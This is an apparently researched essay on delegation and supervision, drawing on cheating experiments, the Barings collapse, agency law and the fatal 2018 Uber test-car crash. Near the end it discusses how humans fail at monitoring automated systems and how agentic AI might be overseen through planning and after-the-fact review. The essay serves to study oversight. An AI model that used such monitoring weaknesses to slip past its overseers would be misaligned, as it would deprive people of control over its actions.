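Nagin and colleagues compared three models of why employees cheat. In the rational cheater model, which is standard in economics, people cheat whenever they expect to gain by it. In the conscience model, people value behaving properly for its own sake and may not even look for opportunities to cheat. In the impulse control model, people give too much weight to immediate rewards, so a bonus this week tempts them to cheat even if they could later lose their jobs.

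All three fit into one condition. Let b be the bonus for another pledge and m the share of pledges that headquarters checks. Let J be the expected cost of a greater risk of dismissal, δ the weight that the employee gives to the future, and k the discomfort of cheating. In simplified form, an employee invents a pledge if

$$b(1-m) > \delta J + k$$

A rational cheater has a small k, a person with a strong conscience has a very large one, and a person with poor impulse control has a δ close to zero. Fewer checks raise the left side because the employee is more likely to keep the bonus. They also reduce J because the company is less likely to notice enough cheating to dismiss anyone.

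Suspicious pledges jumped when checks seemed to stop, as the rational cheater model predicts. The model also predicts that employees with the least to lose will respond most, but they responded less. Among those who thought they could easily find an equally good job, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 0.73 suspicious pledges in the next week, compared with 1.31 among those who thought it would be difficult. Nagin and colleagues suggest that some of the second group may have had poor impulse control and known that it hurt their prospects with other employers. They admit that this is speculation.

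Employees' feelings about the company were a better guide. The survey asked whether it cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among employees with more favourable attitudes, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 0.89 the next week, compared with 1.60 among the rest. The researchers think people who feel well treated find it more unpleasant to cheat their employer, which would give them a larger k.

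That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign these attitudes at random. People who cheat may persuade themselves that the company deserves it, and employees who could have earned more elsewhere also tended to think less of it. So a manager cannot use the survey to estimate how much cheating better treatment would prevent. Nor did everyone whose behaviour stayed the same necessarily have a strong conscience, since some may not have noticed that the checks had stopped.

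The company's employees also seemed unlikely to be especially conscientious. Turnover was high, the pay was close to what many of them could get elsewhere, and they spoke to each donor once and had little connection with the charities. If many of them still did not exploit the lack of checks, the share who behave this way might be higher in jobs that people care about more.

### When control makes people give less

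In the conscience model, supervision can backfire because honest people take it as a sign that their employer expects them to cheat. The call-centre experiment could not test this because the company hid the change, so staff had no reason to see it as a sign of trust. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), the agent could see the principal's decision.

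The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives two for each. The principal can first set a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version, or leave the decision entirely to the agent. Agents state what they would give in each case. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set the minimum.

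Agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points. When the minimum was 5, they gave 12.2 points if the principal imposed it and 25.1 if not. When it was 10, they gave 17.5 and 23.0. About seven in ten principals in these two versions expected something like this and left the agent free. With a minimum of 20, controlled agents gave an average of 25.4, so a strict enough rule could make up for the generosity it discouraged. Most agents who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

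The minimum in this game, however, limits agents' discretion without anyone checking on them. Agents who give less are not being dishonest, because the points are theirs to keep, whereas a fundraiser who invents a pledge is lying for money. Control could therefore make people less generous and still make them less likely to commit fraud, and the same person might respond in both ways.

Other researchers have found the hidden costs too, but often smaller ones. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012. They largely confirmed that the costs exist, but the database records the outcome as mixed. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that laboratory studies in different countries disagree about whether these costs outweigh the benefits of control, and suggest that local institutions might affect how people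 react.

In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues studied nearly 3,000 households outside the laboratory and found little sign of such costs. But unlike employees, households have no boss whose distrust could offend them.

### A bakery that dropped two checklists

The best evidence that supervision can harm an ordinary business comes from a German bakery chain with 145 shops. Its staff filled in checklists about many parts of their work, including when they took bread out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) asked staff and managers which lists took the most time for the least benefit. The company then dropped two of those lists in a randomly chosen half of its shops.

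Sales rose by 2.7 percent in those shops. The researchers found no increase in their combined measure of wasted food and staff theft, and undercover shoppers did not score the shops any lower. RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire*, a summary by the institute that published the study, reports that employees also felt more trusted by management. Their average rating of that trust rose from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and their commitment to the workplace rose from 4.8 to 5.1. The sales gains were similar at busy and quiet times, which suggests that time saved on paperwork was not the main cause.

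Without the lists, fewer shop managers left, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because the lists had given them useful guidance. Before the trial, the regional managers had predicted that about half the shops would do better without the lists. Sales in those shops rose by 5 percent, while the other shops showed no effect. Information such as team size and length of service did not predict the results nearly as well as the regional managers did. In about two-thirds of cases, they explained their choice by mentioning that the shop had few problems, and in about a third, that the staff would be glad to be rid of the lists.

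The two companies removed different things, which may explain why the results from the bakery and the call centres seem to conflict. The bakery still had sales figures, stock records and undercover shoppers, which would probably have revealed a shop that began to neglect its work. At Site D, staff had no sign that anyone could tell a real pledge from an invented one. Each false pledge could also bring a fundraiser closer to a bonus, while the bakery's staff were not paid for ticking boxes.

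### When checking helps and when it harms

Checking is most useful where an agent can gain by hiding something that only a check would reveal. The size of that gain depends partly on how the principal pays. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* examined more than 6,500 donor calls by over 80 workers and found that paying them based on their performance relative to one another raised productivity but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. The model by Nagin and colleagues similarly implies that a company that cannot rely on conscience should pay a smaller bonus for each pledge, as well as checking some of them, because a large bonus rewards invented pledges as much as real ones.

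Friebel and colleagues cite four other randomised workplace trials that found benefits from monitoring, all of which added monitoring rather than removing it. They also describe an experiment in which Belot and Schröder hired students to identify coins and found that monitoring made some aspects of the work worse. A principal who measures only what she monitors can easily miss such losses. A bakery that looked only at its completed checklists, for example, would have seen a perfect record and no reason to drop the checklists.

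The harm also depends on what employees take the supervision to mean. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly introduced surveillance for online workers and varied whether they justified it by the workers' earlier performance. Surveillance had no significant effect on average, but workers produced less when nobody justified its presence or removal this way. So when a principal stops checking, employees may conclude that nobody cares about the work or that the decision was arbitrary, rather than take it as a compliment.

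For the fundraising company, the figures from the test sites suggest keeping at least a few checks. If an employee collects 120 pledges a week, checking 2 percent of them would take about two calls. Dropping those calls would lead to about three more suspicious pledges a week, though this is a rough estimate because results at other sites were uneven. The employee would keep the bonus for any false pledges, and the company would ask people, in a charity's name, for money they had never promised.

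## Barings Bank: a trader left unsupervised, and who answered for it

The fundraising company kept checking its staff in secret after the checks seemed to stop, but Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, did not discover what its trader in Singapore was doing until the money had gone. The trader, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million in unauthorised trades, and the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the official inquiry in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Hansard's *HC Deb 18 July 1995 vol 263 cc1454-73* (1995) records the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, telling Parliament the main findings, which were that Leeson had hidden his trading, Barings had failed to control him, and neither the auditors nor the regulators had noticed.

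### What Leeson was allowed to do

Leeson began trading for Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary, in 1992. Barings allowed him to carry out clients' orders, but he could trade on the bank's own account only as part of what it called switching. This involved futures, contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, and the two prices sometimes differed. If the price was 19,000 in Osaka and 19,020 in Singapore, Leeson could buy in Osaka, sell the same amount in Singapore, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. He would gain 20 points whether share prices rose or fell.

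Barings had therefore delegated both an action (making pairs of opposite trades) and a result (a steady profit at little risk). Leeson could decide which price gaps to trade on and when, but he was not allowed to bet on the direction of the market. He was also not allowed to sell options, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry's report at length. The seller of an option collects a fee and in return must trade later at a set price if the buyer chooses, so the possible loss is practically unlimited.

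Barings set no limit on the size of Leeson's positions because he was supposed to keep them matched, and matched positions carry little risk. This was reasonable as long as he followed his instructions. But a limit is most useful when a trader disobeys, and Leeson did so almost from the start.

Leeson also ran the back office, which confirms, records and pays for trades. Someone else in that job might have noticed a false one. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of a later High Court judgment, *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, the Singapore company in 1992 only executed orders for other Barings companies and their clients, and small brokers there usually put one person in charge of both trading and the back office. In 1993 Leeson began trading on the company's own behalf, but nobody increased the supervision or took the back office away from him. James Bax, the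 managing director in Singapore, had warned in a memo of March 1992 of "setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous" (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

### How account 88888 hid the losses

In July 1992 Leeson set up account 88888. The Singapore company's system listed it as an error account, which brokers use for trades they cannot immediately reconcile, but SIMEX's system listed it as a client account. Leeson had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. It still appeared in another file London received, which covered margin, the deposits an exchange requires against possible losses.

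Leeson then moved losses into the account by trading with himself. An exchange member who holds matching orders from two customers may trade one against the other at the market price. Leeson did this between account 88888 and the switching accounts, and then had his staff record different prices. On 26 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts from a switching account at 18,210, but the books showed an average price of 18,378. Each point was worth 500 yen per contract, so the false price moved

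$$16{,}276 \times (18{,}378 - 18{,}210) \times 500 \approx 1.37 \text{ billion yen}$$

The switching account showed this sum as profit and account 88888 took an equal loss. Staff in London saw only the profit. In most months from February 1993, Leeson also made false entries in account 88888 that brought its balance to zero on the last day of the month, then reversed them the next day.

| Period | Profit reported | Actual loss | Total hidden loss |
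|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Leeson's losses included £2 million from 1992. By the end of 1994, he had sold more than 70,000 options, which would pay off only if the Japanese market stayed calm. On 17 January 1995, an earthquake struck Kobe and share prices fell. Kuprianov recounts in *Derivatives Debacles* that Leeson responded by buying futures on a massive scale, and the market kept falling. The cost of closing his positions raised the loss to £927 million, against Barings' equity of £440 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses in December 1994.

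### Checks that nobody completed

Barings had at least six chances to find out, which the table puts together from Hansard, *Not Just One Man* and Maitland Chambers.

| Check | What it showed or could have shown | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Back office | False prices in the records | Leeson ran it |
| Internal audit, August 1994 | "An excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands | Managers did not carry out its recommendations |
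| Requests for money | Sums that matched no known positions | London paid without comparing them |
| Credit committee | Over £300 million lent to clients, against £31 million of collateral | It never formally reviewed the loans |
| Outside auditors, 1992 and 1993 | A payment with a false date, and margin figures that pointed to unauthorised trading | They accepted the explanation for the first and did not investigate the second |
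| SIMEX's letter, January 1995 | A shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888 | A manager let Leeson draft the reply |

The internal auditors wanted Leeson to stop supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques and approving two kinds of reconciliation. Simon Jones, finance director of the Singapore company, told them this would happen at once, but it never did. Jones later told a court that the chief executive had ordered him to concentrate on problems in New York. The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director* reports that the judge asked why he had not just sent Leeson the report and told him to get on with it. That would have been quick, but it would have left Leeson in charge of removing his own powers.

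London could have seen that the requests for money were odd without relying on Leeson's honesty. From November 1994 they were usually for a round sum, half for clients' positions and half for the bank's own, though the two would almost never need the same margin. A clerk in Singapore knew the day's total and invented figures that added up to it. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that the equal split was "too much of a coincidence", but he blamed poor bookkeeping. A settlements manager recalled jokes about sending somebody's mother out to run the department.

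*Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reports that Hawes had planned to question Leeson in Singapore in October 1994, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. Hawes went again in February with a settlements clerk, Tony Railton, who stayed on and found a $190 million gap in the accounts. On 23 February, Railton finally got Leeson into a meeting and began asking difficult questions. Leeson said he would be back shortly, but he left the country that evening.

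Closer supervision would have cost little compared with the £742 million the bank had sent to Singapore. A clerk had needed less than three weeks with the accounts to get as far as that meeting.

### Trust or neglect

Drummond (2002), in *Living in a fool's paradise*, writes that nobody at Barings suspected the coming catastrophe, despite clear signs of wrongdoing. Hawes's evidence fits this, since he suspected incompetence but missed the dishonesty. The distinction mattered because a dishonest bookkeeper has to be stopped before the next payment, while a careless one needs help.

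Leeson himself wrote the record by which his superiors judged him. They believed he had earned nearly half of the firm's profit in 1994, and he was about to receive a bonus of £450,000. By Taddeo's ratio of successes to attempts, he was an excellent agent on that record. A record can justify giving up supervision only if somebody other than the agent keeps it or can test it.

Much of the missing supervision came from confusion over who was responsible for Leeson, not from anyone's opinion of him. Barings had managers for each region and for each type of business, and Leeson came under both. Bax thought Leeson reported on trading to Ron Baker or Mary Walz, who ran the relevant business from London. Walz thought Fernando Gueler in Tokyo was in charge of Leeson's daily trading, and Gueler thought Walz was. Jones considered his own role administrative. Each relied on a colleague to watch Leeson,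 and none checked that the colleague was doing so.

Barings mostly neglected Leeson rather than trusted him. Nobody there seems to have decided, because of what they believed about him, that he needed less watching. Baker and Walz perhaps came closest. They told the inquiry they thought large profits were possible because Barings had good communications between its offices and many client orders. But this was a belief about the business rather than about Leeson, and the inquiry concluded that neither of them was familiar with how the SIMEX floor worked.

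### Who answered

German police detained Leeson at Frankfurt airport, and Germany extradited him to Singapore, where he pleaded guilty to fraud. The court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

The chairman, Peter Baring, and his deputy, Andrew Tuckey, resigned in April 1995. The British government then asked the courts to disqualify directors, which bars them from managing any company. Disqualification lasts from two to 15 years, according to CMS's *Delegation or abdication*. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties* reports that Baker received six years, Anthony Gamby five and Tuckey four, and that other proceedings disqualified seven more. Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002) reports that Jones's profession also disciplined him. A tribunal found him ultimately responsible for the Singapore company's internal controls and ordered him to pay £5,000 in costs.

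Most of the money came from elsewhere, including the £660 million that the Dutch group ING had to put in when it bought Barings for £1. Kuprianov adds that a charity, the Baring Foundation, owned most of the old equity, while the bank's executive committee held the small fraction of shares that carried votes. The charity lost its investment even though it had no vote on how managers ran the bank.

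### What directors may leave to others

The case against Tuckey, Baker and Gamby, *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, produced the rule that English courts still cite on delegation by directors. *In Re Barings Plc* gives the words of the judge, Jonathan Parker, who made three points:

1. Directors must acquire and keep enough knowledge of the company's business to do their job.
2. They may delegate functions to people below them, and may trust those people's competence and integrity "to a reasonable extent", but they still have a duty to supervise how those people carry out the functions.
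3. No general formula settles how much supervision this requires. It depends on the facts, including the director's role in the company.

"Reasonable" depended on the company's size, business and organisation, and on the director's role, experience and pay. A highly paid executive of a public company has to do more than a modestly paid outside director of a small private one. The court judges a director in the role he actually held, so it is no defence that he would have been competent in an easier post.

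Parker also took warning signs into account. He found that the three directors had left Leeson in control of both offices, had not objectively assessed his activities despite his unusual profits, and had not challenged his growing requests for money. They could have corrected all of these failures without first discovering the fraud.

Unlike a householder who hires a plumber, a director may not plead ignorance of the work he delegates, because he is paid to manage the business. He need not know how to trade futures, but he should be able to ask why a strategy with almost no risk makes so much money, and why bigger rivals have not copied it.

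The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in 2000. *In re Barings plc (No 5)* summarises its view that a breach of duty is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a director unfit. The government also did not have to prove that a director's conduct caused loss. The courts were judging how well the directors supervised, not punishing them for the result. But these proceedings apply only when a company has become insolvent, so directors who supervise just as badly but whose companies happen to stay solvent never face them.

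### The law behind delegation

A director owes the company a duty to supervise. Agency law covers a wider set of relationships, those between principals, agents and the outsiders they deal with. The standard American statement of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Barings came before English and Singaporean courts, but their rules are broadly similar.

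The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. This excludes a night watchman on whom a burglar relies, because the watchman has agreed to nothing. It also excludes dogs and, according to Kleinberger (2011), computer programs. The Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose work the principal controls "or has the right to control", so a principal who stops supervising is still the principal.

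#### Actual and apparent authority

Agents have actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done, including steps that the task implies. Open Casebook gives the example of a car owner who asks someone to repair the brakes. The repairer hardly needs permission for each turn of the socket wrench, but the request does not allow him to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Hobbes left out this rule on how far an open commission extends. A student minding a house in winter could reasonably think that he may have a broken boiler repaired, but probably not that he may replace it with a more expensive one because he likes it.

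Under apparent authority, a person's acts bind a principal if outsiders reasonably believe the person has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, an instruction for American juries, adds that the supposed agent's own acts are never enough to establish such authority.

Leeson had no actual authority to sell options. But Barings had put him in charge of its company on the Singapore exchange, so traders there could reasonably assume that he had it. Under these rules, Barings would have to honour the trades. The rules seem hard on Barings, but without them everyone who dealt with Leeson would have had to telephone London first. A private limit on an agent's powers lets the principal claim against the agent, but it does not protect her from outsiders who could not have known about it.

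#### Duties that stand in for watching

Agents must act loyally for the principal's benefit. They may not take secret payments from third parties, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for themselves. The principal can consent to any of this, but only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. The Restatement also requires agents to stay within their actual authority, to act with the care and competence normal for agents doing similar work, and to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know.

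These duties let a principal supervise her agent less. She does not have to foresee and forbid every way an agent might profit at her expense, because the duty of loyalty covers the gaps in her instructions. Under the duty to disclose, the agent should tell her bad news that she would otherwise have to look for. If the agent breaks these duties, the principal can claim compensation.

A principal's claim against her agent is useful only if she discovers the breach and the agent can pay. Leeson broke the duty to disclose for more than two years, and no trader could repay £827 million. In CMI's *Nick Leeson*, he traces the affair to a junior colleague's mistake, which he should have reported the next day to a superior whom he remembers as "a pretty nasty man". He has an obvious interest in this version, but it is plausible that agents hide more from principals who punish bad news. A legal duty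 will not change that unless agents are likely to be exposed by a record outside their control, which at a bank the back office is responsible for keeping.

### Should a blameless principal pay?

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Under the Restatement, an act is outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A fundraiser who deceives a donor to obtain a pledge is probably acting within the scope of employment, but one who steals a car on the way home is not.

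Barings had to answer for Leeson even though it was his main victim. When its Singapore subsidiary sued its auditors, Deloitte & Touche, they replied that Leeson had lied to them. The High Court held that the subsidiary was in principle liable for those lies, but that it could still claim damages because the auditors should have detected the fraud the lies were meant to conceal. The court found the auditors negligent, but also counted Leeson's fault and the managers' failures against the subsidiary. It cut the damages by 50 percent for losses up to mid-August 1993, by 60 percent for the rest of that year and by 80 percent for the first four months of 1994. The auditors owed nothing for later losses, because by then Barings should have investigated Leeson itself.

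The usual argument for making even a careful employer pay is that it chose the employee, set the task and takes the profit, while the injured stranger did none of these. Employees also rarely have enough money to compensate anyone. Making employers pay for all harm gives them a reason to add checks that no court would think of requiring. Suppose such a check would cost £1,000 and prevent an expected £3,000 of harm to outsiders. An employer who pays only for carelessness saves £1,000 by skipping the check, while one who pays for all harm loses £2,000 on average.

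Some harm would happen whatever the employer did, and making the employer pay for it cannot improve supervision. In those cases, the rule works as compulsory insurance for outsiders. This is still defensible for a bank, because it can spread the cost over thousands of transactions and because the loss would otherwise fall on someone who had even less control over the agent.

The incentive argument assumes that whoever pays for a loss can also improve the supervision, but at Barings much of the loss fell on the Baring Foundation, which had no vote. Liability for the company therefore needs to be combined with consequences for the individuals who ran it. The standards for the two should differ, because a blameless employer can fairly owe compensation, but it would be unjust to bar a director from business for a fraud that no reasonable supervision would have caught. *Re Barings* requires serious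 incompetence before a court disqualifies a director. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, writes that managers "delegate execution, not accountability". This is right about the duty to supervise, but Leeson was also accountable for the fraud itself.

The rule is harder to defend for a household. The Restatement treats unpaid helpers as employees if the principal has the right to control how they do the work. If a student looking after a flat lets a bath overflow and ruins the ceiling below, the owner's liability could depend on whether she had that right, even though she was abroad, paid him nothing and had picked him with care. She cannot spread the cost as a bank can, so the main argument for making her pay is that the neighbour had no say in who got the keys.

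## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian under human supervision

At Barings, several managers each thought a colleague was watching the trader. Uber assigned supervision of its self-driving test cars more clearly. It paid an operator to sit behind the wheel of each one, watch it drive and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking toward the bottom of the dashboard until about a second before the crash.

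The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had delegated the driving to software in a Volvo XC90 and the supervision to Vasquez. The software handled everything from traffic lights to overtaking on an 11.2-mile loop. Vasquez had to watch both the road and the software, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. The software was still under development, so mistakes were likely, and Uber relied on her to catch them.

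### What the car detected

The car's radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The sensors tracked her from then on, but the software never identified her as a person crossing the road.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or an unknown object. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that type usually go. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again.

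| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
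| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Plotting Herzberg's positions would have shown her moving steadily from left to right. The software could have predicted this movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, even though Uber trained its operators for such crossings and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

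### Why it did not brake

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer round Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but took no action for a second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no sound or light to alert her when it began.

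After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and started to plan a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much Uber's limits on braking mattered. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s². If the brakes had reached that level at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at

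$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s} \approx 18 \text{ mph}$$

But Uber also capped how quickly the braking could build up, at 5 m/s³. Under both limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The software needed to recognise the danger sooner or brake much harder.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on ranking the commands, so that both systems could run together.

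### A supervisor whom nobody supervised

Vasquez's phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the place where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. One glance, on the same stretch of road during the lap before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds. But her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

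Until the previous autumn, a second employee would have been in the car. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made it easier to record events and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, still used two people. A second employee could also have watched the road, and would probably have objected to the television show.

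Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber trusted her on the basis of three weeks of training and a record it had hardly tested. Her disciplinary record was clean and she had won an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but neither showed whether she watched the road.

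Arizona did not check either. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a safe stop. The requirement did not apply to cars with a person inside, so Uber did not have to make this declaration for the car Vasquez was in.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. But the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring a machine for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Researchers call this automation complacency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch for the machine's rare mistakes, a task people are especially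 unsuited to.

Complacency can cancel out much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 laps and the operator misses one mistake in ten, so that one lap in 10,000 ends in a crash. Engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, but the operator relaxes and misses half of its mistakes:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

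The software is ten times better, but the car is only twice as safe.

Operators also get little warning from their own experience. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, while Uber's whole fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. If the cars made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 laps, she would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one, while Uber could have expected about five. She could easily have concluded that watching was pointless, even though the company had good reason to know it wasn't.

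This does not fully explain what she did. Operators whose attention fades usually start out attentive, but Vasquez put her phone in place about 15 minutes before the drive began. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. It may well have been both, since she may have stopped taking the job seriously over many uneventful shifts. The distinction hardly matters for Uber, because a company with 254 operators in Tempe should have expected some of them to do this.

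As a partial remedy, guide dog handlers rehearse dangerous moments on quiet roads. Uber later added a camera that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in the car.

### Supervision before and after the drive

If people supervise a machine badly while it is working, it makes sense to put more effort into the times before and after. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues for this using the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks: planning the work, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As a machine does more by itself, monitoring it without losing the benefit of automation becomes harder, so the principal should do more planning and teaching beforehand and more learning afterwards.

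Beforehand, she writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand control back to a person. Afterwards, she compares what it did with these instructions and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues want this to complement live intervention, which is still needed when a handover condition occurs.

They had software agents in mind, but most of Uber's failures also happened before or after a drive. Uber could have designed its software to handle jaywalkers, kept the second operator and solved the radar problem before testing on public roads. Between drives, supervisors could have watched the recordings. This might have exposed Vasquez if she had also looked away from the road on earlier shifts, and it would have shown the other operators that supervisors were checking.

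A handover condition is useful only if the person has time to act on it. Uber's car silently waited a second for Vasquez to take over, then alerted her a fifth of a second before impact. With cars, learning can't all wait until afterwards, since the first serious mistake may kill someone. Much of it has to come from near misses and simulations. When Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Simulating a jaywalker before the crash could have exposed the flaw.

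### Who answered

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on terms that neither side disclosed (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She sent the case back and asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

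In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash had only been a matter of time once Uber sent her out alone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators weakly and failing to deal with complacency. Other factors were Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Uber had to explain itself to investigators, who could only make recommendations. It also lost permission to test in Arizona. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit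 for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

#### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) coined the term for cases in which people blame an automated system's failure on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

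This only partly describes Tempe. Vasquez could have braked at any time, and if she had been watching, she would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Her job was to watch the road, so it was fair to hold her responsible. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but only someone who waited for the alert would have needed to.

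The comparison fits better for how the courts divided the consequences. If Uber had fired Vasquez a week earlier, her replacement would have sat alone in the same car, with the Volvo's emergency braking switched off and a camera whose recordings hardly anyone watched. A careful replacement might have saved Herzberg, but Uber would not have known whether it had hired one. Punishing Vasquez did not reduce that risk, which the company's managers had created.

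### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers fear that nobody may be responsible when an autonomous machine does harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued this about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Their arguments can be combined as follows.

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
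2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do.
3. So they are not responsible for harm that it causes in ways they could not foresee.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

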